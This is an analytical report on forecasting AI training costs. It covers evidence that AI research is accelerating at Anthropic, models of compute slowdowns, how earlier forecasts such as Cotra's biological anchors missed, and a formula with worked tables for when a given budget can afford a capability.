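The best evidence for a general speed-up at one developer comes from capability scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal company data, including scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities had been advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

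Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that for capability progress to double in speed, efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Efficiency has to speed up more because capabilities also depend on training compute, which AI research assistance doesn't directly increase.

Suppose, using the report's earlier rates, that training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 10×, Ho's central judgement, so effective compute grows 50×. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow 50 × 50, or 2,500×, a year. With compute still growing 5×, efficiency has to grow 500×. On a logarithmic scale that is 2.7 times as fast as before, in line with Cotra's estimate. At the ends of METR's interval, efficiency has to grow about 32× and 25,000× a year. Rates this high are hard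 to believe as falls in the cost of a fixed capability, which is a good reason to check the assumptions in between before converting a capability index into a cost.

Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. If computing for experiments doesn't grow faster, tripling the rate of efficiency gains takes nine times as much research labour. Further gains also become harder to find, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the boost at the time was 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic staff reported informally.

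Others see a one-off gain in the same data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The field as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, and AI research assistance may have contributed much less than METR believes.

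The earlier acceleration is well documented. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three of four measures, the best fit used separate lines for models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

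The Anthropic data also fit a jump plus a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. At that slope, the calculation above gives efficiency growth of about 120× a year instead of 500×. The jump may come largely from additional compute.

Outsiders can't settle the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence and its critics did not, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight. But METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

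Even if METR is right, limited computing power could restrict how much research speeds up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that milder bottlenecks might appear later. Some innovations may also depend on ever-larger training runs, in which case additional AI researchers would help less if those runs stopped growing. METR says it foresees no bottlenecks, which counts against this, but its reasons are redacted.

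### If growth in computing slows

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how a slowdown in computing would affect AI progress. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

yearly growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ describes how much additional experiments speed up research, and β describes how quickly further gains become harder to find. As A rises, the same experiments bring smaller percentage gains. Efficiency can keep growing steadily only if experimental compute grows fast enough to compensate, which leads to:

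growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

These growth rates are logarithmic. For example, if experimental compute grows 4× a year and λ ÷ β is 0.9, efficiency grows about 3.5× a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If experimental compute then grows only 2× a year, efficiency growth drops to about 1.9× a year. Over five years, the required compute would fall 23-fold instead of 525-fold. Efficiency growth moves halfway to its new rate within months.

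If growth in training and experimental compute slows together, growth in the time horizon slows in proportion. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in 2025, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

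Those delays apply to capabilities that nobody has achieved yet, so it would be wrong to add four or seven years to the date when a small laboratory can reproduce an existing model. Only the slower growth of efficiency applies to a cost forecast, and even then distillation might continue to make existing capabilities cheaper while progress at the frontier slowed.

The model's weakest assumption is that only experimental compute limits research. This rules out the possibility that AI labour speeds up progress while compute grows as before, which has already happened if METR is right about Anthropic. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the model, and faster growth in labour can then offset some of the slowdown in compute. They also assume that the relationship between compute and time horizon will stay the same. It held reasonably well across four orders of magnitude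 in two model families but flattened somewhat at the top of that range, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

A shortage of good training data could slow efficiency gains too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the small-scale experiment in which better data saved more compute than better model design. If that also holds at larger scale, and synthetic data is a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of gains would run out, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this. They also mention that automated researchers could instead speed up work on data, because comparing datasets is straightforward.

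### From private progress to other developers' costs

Even if efficiency gains are really accelerating at OpenAI or Anthropic, costs may not fall for anyone else at first. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledges that publishing even the loss figures reveals more about OpenAI's position to competitors. Outsiders benefit later, when methods are published or rediscovered, when staff change employers, or when a stronger model's outputs become available to train on.

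Suppose efficiency has been growing 3× a year everywhere, and the leading developers' rate then rises to 10×. If outsiders get each gain 18 months later, their rate will stay at 3× for those 18 months and then rise to 10×. Three years after the leaders speed up, their required compute will have fallen 1,000-fold and the outsiders' about 160-fold. A forecaster who applied the leaders' rate to everyone would underestimate the outsiders' compute needs by a factor of six. If the methods never spread, the outsiders' requirement would fall only 27-fold.

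Loss at the frontier also doesn't measure the cost of reaching a fixed capability. OpenAI's newest models have much lower losses than GPT-4, but the series doesn't show how much compute OpenAI would now need to match GPT-4's loss of 0.91. OpenAI could find out by training a model to that loss with its current methods and recording the compute. Repeating this every year would give an efficiency rate for pretraining that larger runs could not inflate. That rate would still leave out post-training, so a forecast about mathematics or programming would need a corresponding test of the finished model.

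### Continuation, acceleration and slowdown as separate cases

The evidence supports several quite different futures, which a forecaster can treat separately instead of blending into one rate. The yearly factors below are illustrative, with Ho's 10× as the middle case.

| Case | What would produce it | Efficiency growth | Fall in required compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Growth in compute slows, or good data runs short | 3× a year | 27-fold |
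| Trend continues | New methods keep offsetting the growing difficulty of research | 10× a year | 1,000-fold |
| Faster | AI speeds up research and the methods spread | 30× a year | 27,000-fold |

One benefit is a more realistic spread of outcomes. The causes in the table last for years, so a slow first year makes a slow second year more likely. Drawing each year's rate independently therefore makes the forecast look much more certain than it is. If the three cases are equally likely, independent draws give three slow years in a row a chance of only 1 in 27, but the chance is 1 in 3 if the same case holds for the whole period.

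Separate cases also keep related assumptions consistent. If growth in computing slows, developers will probably buy fewer chips than expected, which could lower rental prices even as efficiency gains weaken. If AI speeds up research, leading developers may be in the faster case while a university without access to their methods or models stays on the old trend, so the forecaster can use different rates for the two groups.

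New evidence is also easier to use because it bears on particular cases. Slower growth in research computing would favour the slower case. The faster case would gain support if the compute that outside developers need to match an existing model kept falling faster than the old trend predicts. Another low loss from OpenAI would be weaker evidence unless OpenAI also disclosed how much compute it used.

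## How far past forecasts have missed

Some forecasts of AI spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency are now old enough to check. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which models when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to guess how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how much companies would spend on one training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The last two also determine the cost of reaching a fixed capability.

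The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about similar quantities. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into the terms of Cotra's model. The table gives both sets of forecasts, with halving and doubling times converted to yearly factors.

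| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | about $490 million in 2025 |
| Growth in that cost | about 4× a year to 2025, then 1.3× | 1.1× a year, 2024 to 2050 | 3.5× a year since 2020 |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3× a year from 2025 | 1.2× a year, 2024 to 2050 | 1.3× to 1.5× a year |
| Compute efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | 1.5× a year, 2024 to 2030, for image classifiers | about 3× a year, or more with post-training |

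Some of these forecasts run to 2050 or later, so the first few years are only an early test of them.

### Spending and hardware

Cotra's forecast that training spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 was within about a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, by both the rental and the ownership method. Reaching $1 billion would have required spending to double about every six months, or grow 4× a year, which is close to the 3.5× that Epoch measures.

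The superforecasters were much further off. By early 2023, GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million had already passed their median forecast for the end of 2024. Growth of 3.5× a year up to Grok 4 implies a cost of about $140 million in 2024, four times their median and twice their 95th percentile of $70 million. The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar reproduces, help explain the miss. One team thought training costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years. Another expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to reduce spending, but developers used the savings to train larger models.

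Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. In its original settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing grows 19% a year, and the share of that computing used for training grows 55% a year. Together, these rates imply that training spending grows about 1.9× a year. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judges both Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending. That is fair to Cotra but generous to Davidson, since even the slower measured rate, which starts from 2016, is 2.4× a year.

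Hardware forecasts had small errors in the annual rate of improvement, but they compound. If price-performance improves 1.49× a year, a forecast made with Cotra's rate of 1.32× will be off by a factor of 1.8 after five years, and one made with the superforecasters' 1.18× will be off by a factor of about 3.

The starting level is harder to score. In 2022 Cotra raised the forecast for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ because a new chip performed two to three times as many operations per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were getting closer to their chips' rated speed. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷. Using an Epoch estimate from 2023, Hadshar found that hardware had already exceeded the superforecasters' 90% interval and that Cotra's revised figure would prove more accurate.

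By contrast, DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2024, at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. By that measure, the superforecasters were almost exactly right and Cotra's revised forecast was several times too high. The two comparisons probably disagree because the tournament's question was about the retail price of a chip, while V3's figure is based on rent and the speed DeepSeek achieved in practice.

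Some superforecasters also made the simpler mistake of using faulty data. One team said five of its eight forecasters had done so. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices that were worse than what chip buyers could already get.

### The miss on efficiency

The forecasters' largest error by far was in compute efficiency. Astral Codex Ten reports that they assumed it would improve by 30% a year, or 1.3×, while the measured rate was 200%, or 3×. Over five years, improvement of 1.3× a year cuts the required compute by a factor of 3.7, while 3× a year cuts it by a factor of 243. A cost forecast based on the lower rate would be about 65 times too high. If Ho's central judgement of 10× a year is right, it would be about 27,000 times too high.

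Cotra described the basis for this input as thin and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest of them. The newest needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

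Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, which moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Cotra argued, sensibly, that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image classification but not for a broad capability that no model has yet. Cotra added that a broad capability might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

The adjustment explains only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, since the raw trend of 1.7× was also far below 3×. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while frontier language models still had a lot of room to improve. The superforecasters in the tournament predicted 1.5× on the same image-classification measure, which was a better forecast than Cotra's. But two months after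 the tournament closed, Epoch estimated the rate for image classifiers at 2.5× a year.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Cotra's model uses single values for the price and efficiency trends. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that this made the model overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. Alexander suggests that entering these inputs as distributions might have shown how much the result depended on efficiency.

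Ranges help only if they are wide enough. In 2023, Epoch AI built a similar model that drew each input at random from a distribution, ran thousands of simulated futures, and counted the share in which enough compute was available by each year. Its first 80% interval for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91%. That October, Epoch replaced it with an interval that did not overlap the first, 146% to 246%.

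The two intervals don't overlap, although Epoch's researchers published them within a few months of each other. They first used the trend for the largest training runs, then decided the trend for all significant runs was a better guide. Each interval covered the uncertainty within one set of data but not the uncertainty about which set to use. Epoch's current figure of 3.5× is at the very top of the second interval and far outside the first.

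Differences of this size move forecast dates by decades. The superforecasters' inputs move the median date in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow so slowly. In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's measured rates, and Alexander reports that the date moved earlier, from 2043 to 2030. Only part of that change came from the measured rates, which on their own moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's higher estimate of how much AI research existing models could already automate.

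### Two predictions for September 2026

In December 2025, Scher used the estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* to predict how little training compute a model would need to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index a year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Scher started from that model, which was released on September 29, 2025, and scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. The critic of Scher's method then made a competing prediction from the same data.

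| | Central prediction (operations) | 80% interval | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20×, from 2× to 200× |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13×, from 4× to 63× |

Scher had expected the critic to predict much slower progress and was surprised by how close the two were. The critic replied that the number was a forecast of the test result, which would probably overstate real progress in catching up.

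Nobody can resolve either prediction as written, because Artificial Analysis changed the index before the deadline. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. On August 6, 2026, less than eight weeks before the deadline, the top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model of any size scored 65 on the index in use. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on September 4. Any model that reached 65 on it by the end of the month would have been a new frontier model, almost certainly trained with far more compute than either interval allowed.

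Taken literally, both predictions therefore failed, but only because Artificial Analysis made the tests harder. A fair check would require running the small models of 2026 on the ten benchmarks that made up the index in 2025, as well as good estimates of the models' training compute. Another option is to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a newer version and find the cheapest model that matches it, but that would measure something different. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 consists of nine evaluations and gives most of the weight to long tasks, such as changing an existing code base or preparing business documents from thousands of files. Scher and the critic would have avoided most of this trouble by naming a version of the index.

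Even a clean result might not have distinguished the fast estimates from the slow ones. If the required compute had fallen only 3.4-fold, the field-wide yearly rate that Mertens and colleagues found, the answer would have been about 1.1 × 10²⁴, just outside the critic's interval but well inside Scher's.

### How errors grow in other technologies

AI forecasts have a short record, so this section also draws on technologies with decades of cost data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) tested a simple forecasting rule on 53 of them by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, making a forecast using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates and technologies shows how large the errors usually are.

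Their rule treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock is a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A good or bad year shifts the cost permanently, and later progress continues from the new level. Fitting a straight line to the data instead implies that the cost will return to the line after an unusual year.

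To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends the latest cost at that rate. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks will occur, and because they are independent their variances add up to σ² × τ. Second, the estimate of μ is itself a little off. Its variance is σ² ÷ m, and since the forecaster applies it τ times over, it contributes σ² × τ² ÷ m. The sum is:

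variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term dominates in short forecasts and the second in long ones. They are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data go back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cost is now $10 million and has fallen 4× a year on average over five yearly changes. Suppose also that σ is 0.2 orders of magnitude, so a typical shock raises or lowers the cost by a factor of about 1.6. The central forecast for three years ahead is $10 million ÷ 64, or about $156,000. The error variance is 0.04 × (3 + 9 ÷ 5), or 0.192, so the standard deviation is 0.44 orders of magnitude. If σ is known exactly, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side, a factor of 3.6, and runs from about $43,000 to $570,000.

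In practice the forecaster has to estimate σ from the same five changes. The error then follows a Student t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution and widens the interval to a factor of 4.7 on either side, or about $33,000 to $730,000. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger still.

Their most useful result is that a single formula described the errors reasonably well across very different technologies, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. The formula allows for bad luck and a short record, but it assumes the data measure the right thing and μ stays the same.

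Cotra's efficiency input relied on data that measured the wrong thing. Extending the image-classification trend for five years predicts a fall of 1.1 orders of magnitude, while a rate of 3× a year gives 2.4. With seven yearly changes and the same invented σ of 0.2, the formula gives the error a standard deviation of about 0.6. The actual error would be more than twice that, so even a properly calculated interval would probably have missed.

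### Experience curves and expert judgement

Instead of extending a trend over time, forecasters can relate cost to experience, usually measured as the total number of units ever made. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time this total doubles. Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, developed error estimates for such forecasts and tested them on 51 products and technologies. They also explained why the method often gives nearly the same answer as a time trend. When production grows exponentially, experience doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year.

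Experience curves and time trends give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20% and experience doubles every two years, the cost falls about 1.12× a year. If experience starts doubling only every four years, an experience curve predicts a fall of 1.06× a year, while a time trend still predicts 1.12×. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a slowdown in computing has the same structure, with experimental compute in place of production. An experience curve for AI would need an agreed measure of experience, and it isn't obvious whether to use experimental compute, models trained or researcher-years.

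*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) tested experts' forecasts of energy costs against those from simple models of past data. The models generally did better at forecasting 2019 costs, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Green-energy policies had changed the market in ways that past data did not reflect and most experts had not anticipated.

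The tournament's results are similar on expertise but different on bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and neither group's individual members beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat that rule. The comparison somewhat favours simple rules, since many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

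Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on four benchmarks. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts gave 24.6%. The least expected result was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Correcting every expert forecast towards faster progress would therefore be a mistake. The better-supported approach is to start from the measured trend and adjust it only on good evidence, as Cotra's slower rate for efficiency also suggests.

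### Why AI may be harder to forecast

The error formula gives much wider intervals when the record is short. With 20 yearly changes and σ at 0.2, the 80% interval for a forecast three years ahead is a factor of about 3 on either side. With only two changes, it is a factor of nearly 50. Part of the difference comes from the uncertain drift, but most of it arises because the usual size of the shocks can barely be estimated from two changes. Scher's catch-up rates are based on little more than two years of data. Hardware prices have a much longer record, so the formula suits them better.

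Technologies such as solar panels and hydrogen also have a constant unit of output. A kilogram of hydrogen was the same product in 2024 as in 2014. By contrast, Artificial Analysis has changed its scale several times since Scher's prediction, and Epoch AI changed the method behind its capability index in November 2026. Revisions like these keep tests useful for comparing new models but interrupt the long data series that a hindcast needs.

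The drift may also change, as it did when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from that month would have been 8 points too low after one year and 16 after two. By contrast, growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since then.

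Alexander takes a more favourable view of the record. By his count, AI trends have changed sharply only twice, in the size of training runs around 2010 and in the length of tasks models could complete around 2024. Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable has mostly held up, and correcting the forecast's efficiency estimate alone would have brought it close to current expectations. Still, one sharp change every decade or so is enough to make many five-year forecasts wrong, and the 2024 change was in capability per unit of training compute, the quantity a cost forecast most needs to get right.

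## Turning a rate of cost decline into a date

Suppose that training a model to a given capability costs C today, that compute efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, and that hardware price-performance grows by a factor of h. After t years the cost is:

C ÷ (a × h)^t

A budget of B is enough once the cost has fallen to B. Solving for the time this takes gives the waiting time, T:

T = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ (ln a + ln h)

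The numerator is the gap between cost and budget, and the denominator is how much of that gap closes each year, both on a logarithmic scale. The formula adds a date to the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. The budget B and the cost C must cover the same items.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and a group has $1 million to spend. Here h is 1.37, a cautious choice among the published hardware estimates of 1.3× to 1.5× a year. The table uses four rates of efficiency growth. The lowest and highest are the ends of the 80% interval in Ho's survey for Epoch AI, 10× is Ho's central judgement, and 3× is close to the rates from several of the fitted equations.

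| Efficiency growth | Total fall in cost | Wait until $10 million is enough | Wait until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 2.7× a year | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3× a year | 4.1× a year | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10× a year | 13.7× a year | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 50× a year | 68.5× a year | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

If the forecast starts in January 2027, the $1 million group gets the capability in February 2028 at the fastest rate, October 2028 at 10×, and July 2031 at the slowest. The $10 million group waits half as long, because $10 million is halfway between $1 million and $100 million on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49×, the four waits for the $1 million group would be 4.2, 3.1, 1.7 and 1.1 years.

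### Why the range stretches towards late dates

Ho's interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, since 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10, but the resulting dates are not evenly spaced. Compared with the central case, the slow rate delays the $1 million date by 2.8 years, while the fast rate brings it forward by only 0.7 years. The wait at 10× a year is already short, so faster progress can't shorten it by much, but slower progress can lengthen it considerably. If efficiency stopped improving, cheaper hardware alone would take 14.6 years to close the gap.

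Averaging rates can therefore make the expected wait look too short. A forecaster who thinks declines of 2× and 50× a year are equally likely should expect an average wait of 2.8 years. Averaging the two rates first gives 26× a year and a wait of 1.3 years, less than half as long. Medians are safer, because the median rate always gives the median date when the rate is the only uncertain input. For the same reason, Ho's 80% interval for the rate becomes an 80% interval of 1.1 to 4.6 years for the wait, with a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait.

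The interval also widens as the budget shrinks. The waits at the 2× and 50× rates differ by 1.7 years when the cost is ten times the budget, 3.5 years when it is a hundred times, and 5.2 years when it is a thousand times. A forecast for large companies can therefore be fairly precise even when a forecast for individuals from the same evidence is not.

### Which inputs matter most

An error in the starting cost moves the date by the same amount, however large the gap. If the true cost is three times the estimate, the wait grows by ln 3 ÷ (ln a + ln h), which is 0.4 years at 10× a year and 1.1 years at 2×. Estimates of DeepSeek-V3's cost ranged about twentyfold depending on the accounting method, a difference that would move the date by 1.1 years at 10× and 3.0 years at 2×.

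The next table varies one input at a time in the $1 million example and keeps the others at their central values, with efficiency growing 10× a year.

| Input | Range | Wait | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 50× to 2× a year | 1.1 to 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Starting cost | $33 million to $300 million | 1.3 to 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Chip rents | unchanged, or 63% higher throughout | 1.8 to 1.9 years | 0.2 years |
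| Hardware growth | 1.66× to 1.36× a year | 1.6 to 1.8 years | 0.1 years |

Efficiency growth affects the date about four times as much as the starting cost does, and the two hardware inputs hardly affect it. By March 2026, H100 contract rents had risen 63% above the hardware trend. Even if the shortage behind that rise never eased, it would delay the date by only about two months.

This order depends on the case. When efficiency grows only 2× a year, hardware accounts for more of the cost decline, and its range of growth rates spreads the dates over 0.8 years. The same range of starting costs then spreads them over 2.2 years. The starting cost also matters more when it is close to the budget. If it is only three times the budget, a threefold error in either direction matters about as much as the whole of Ho's interval. A forecaster in that position would improve the estimate more by getting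 an accurate quote for chips than by reading another paper on algorithmic progress.

Unlike the other inputs, the budget is the forecaster's choice, so two people who agree on all the evidence can publish quite different dates. Counting a capability as accessible at $10 million instead of $1 million brings the date forward by 0.9 years at a 10× rate of decline and by 2.3 years at 2×.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

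#### A changing rate

The formula also works when the rate changes, if the forecaster adds up the decline year by year. Suppose efficiency grows 10× in the first year and 3× a year after that. The cost falls to $7.3 million by the end of the first year and reaches $1 million after 2.4 years in total, between the 1.8 and 3.3 years that the two constant rates give. Uneven progress affects short waits more. If hardware price-performance stayed flat throughout the wait, as it nearly did from 2023 to mid-2024, the central case would take 2.0 years instead of 1.8.

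If the group's budget also grows by a factor of g a year, ln g is added to the other two terms in the denominator. A budget that doubles every year cuts the wait from 4.6 to 2.7 years at the slow rate, but only from 1.8 to 1.4 years at the 10× rate.

#### Different rates for different developers

In the earlier invented example, three scale-dependent innovations cut the required compute 41-fold instead of 64-fold. That shortfall delays the date by two months if costs fall 10× a year, or by five months if they fall 2× a year.

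Secret methods could cause a longer delay. Suppose C is what the capability costs the leading developers, and outsiders always use methods that are L years old. The outsiders' extra wait is:

L × ln a ÷ (ln a + ln h)

With a lag of 18 months, they wait 1.3 years longer at 10× a year and a year longer at 2×. The extra wait is shorter than the lag because chips keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If C instead comes from a model that outsiders built with public methods, it already includes the lag, so adding the extra wait would count the lag twice.

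#### Costs that do not fall

If part of the budget has to pay for something that stays at a constant price, F, only B − F is left for computing:

T = ln(C ÷ (B − F)) ÷ (ln a + ln h)

If fixed costs take up half of the $1 million budget, the central case takes three months longer. If they take up 90%, it takes almost eleven months longer, and if they take up all of it, the budget is never enough. A modest error in estimating fixed costs therefore matters little when the budget is much larger than those costs, but it can determine whether a budget only slightly larger is ever enough.

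Skilled staff are the most obvious fixed cost. Pilz and colleagues caution that plenty of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are difficult to engineer and need talented researchers. They add that one organisation could hold much of the high-quality data in a field, and cheaper compute would then help its rivals less. But treating the price of data as constant may be too pessimistic, because good public datasets exist.

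Memory sets another kind of minimum. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model takes nine chips, and training takes several times as much memory as storage. At $28,000 per chip, a buyer would therefore spend at least $250,000 before training starts. A renter can instead use many chips for a short time and pay for roughly the same number of chip-hours as with a few chips for longer, so memory mostly matters to renters when providers have no large blocks of chips to offer, as in the shortage of early 2026.

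#### A moving target

The formula also applies only to a fixed level of capability. In some uses, such as trading or litigation, the goal is to outperform an opponent, and Pilz and colleagues note that even a small lead can then bring outsized benefits. The cost of matching the best current model grows about 3.5× a year, by Epoch AI's estimate of frontier training costs, so a developer with a constant budget never catches up.

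Even a forecast about fixed capabilities has to be redone for each new frontier model. If next year's leading model costs $350 million and training costs fall 10× a year, the $1 million group will wait 2.2 years for it, compared with 1.8 years for this year's model. If training costs fall 2× a year, the wait grows from 4.6 to 5.8 years.

### From one budget to many

A forecast based on a single budget gives the date when buyers with that budget can afford a capability. How widespread the capability becomes depends on how many organisations have budgets of each size. No public source lists these budgets, but counts of existing models give a rough idea.

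As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 above 10²³ operations at about the same time. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore raised the count about tenfold, so each tenfold reduction roughly tripled the number of models. At DeepSeek's price, the two thresholds correspond to about $16 million and $160,000. The tripling is probably an underestimate, because small models are easier to miss.

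Suppose, for illustration, that ten organisations can afford the $100 million run today, and that each tenfold cut in the price triples the number. This is how many could afford it later:

| Efficiency growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| 3× a year | 20 | 39 | 76 |
| 10× a year | 35 | 120 | 420 |
| 50× a year | 75 | 560 | 4,200 |

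Unlike the dates, these counts change more under the fast rate than under the slow one. After two years, the fast rate adds 440 organisations to the central figure, while the slow rate removes only 94. The two changes are proportionally equal, since the fast rate multiplies the central figure by about 4.6 and the slow rate divides it by about 4.6. A forecaster who wants to avoid the long tail of late dates can therefore choose a year and forecast that year's count on a logarithmic scale.

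Variation in budgets across organisations also adds uncertainty. If "widespread" means that 100 organisations can afford a capability, reaching that number takes 1.8 years in the central case. It would take 2.9 years if each tenfold price cut only doubled the number of organisations that can afford it, and 1.3 years if each cut multiplied the number by five. This 1.6-year difference is larger than the effect of a threefold error in the starting cost, and forecasts based on a single budget omit it.

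### A published forecast of model counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds of training compute. Regulators use such thresholds. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Kumar and Manning assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1× a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes to training released models. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

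| End of year | Above 10²⁵ operations: median (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ operations: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
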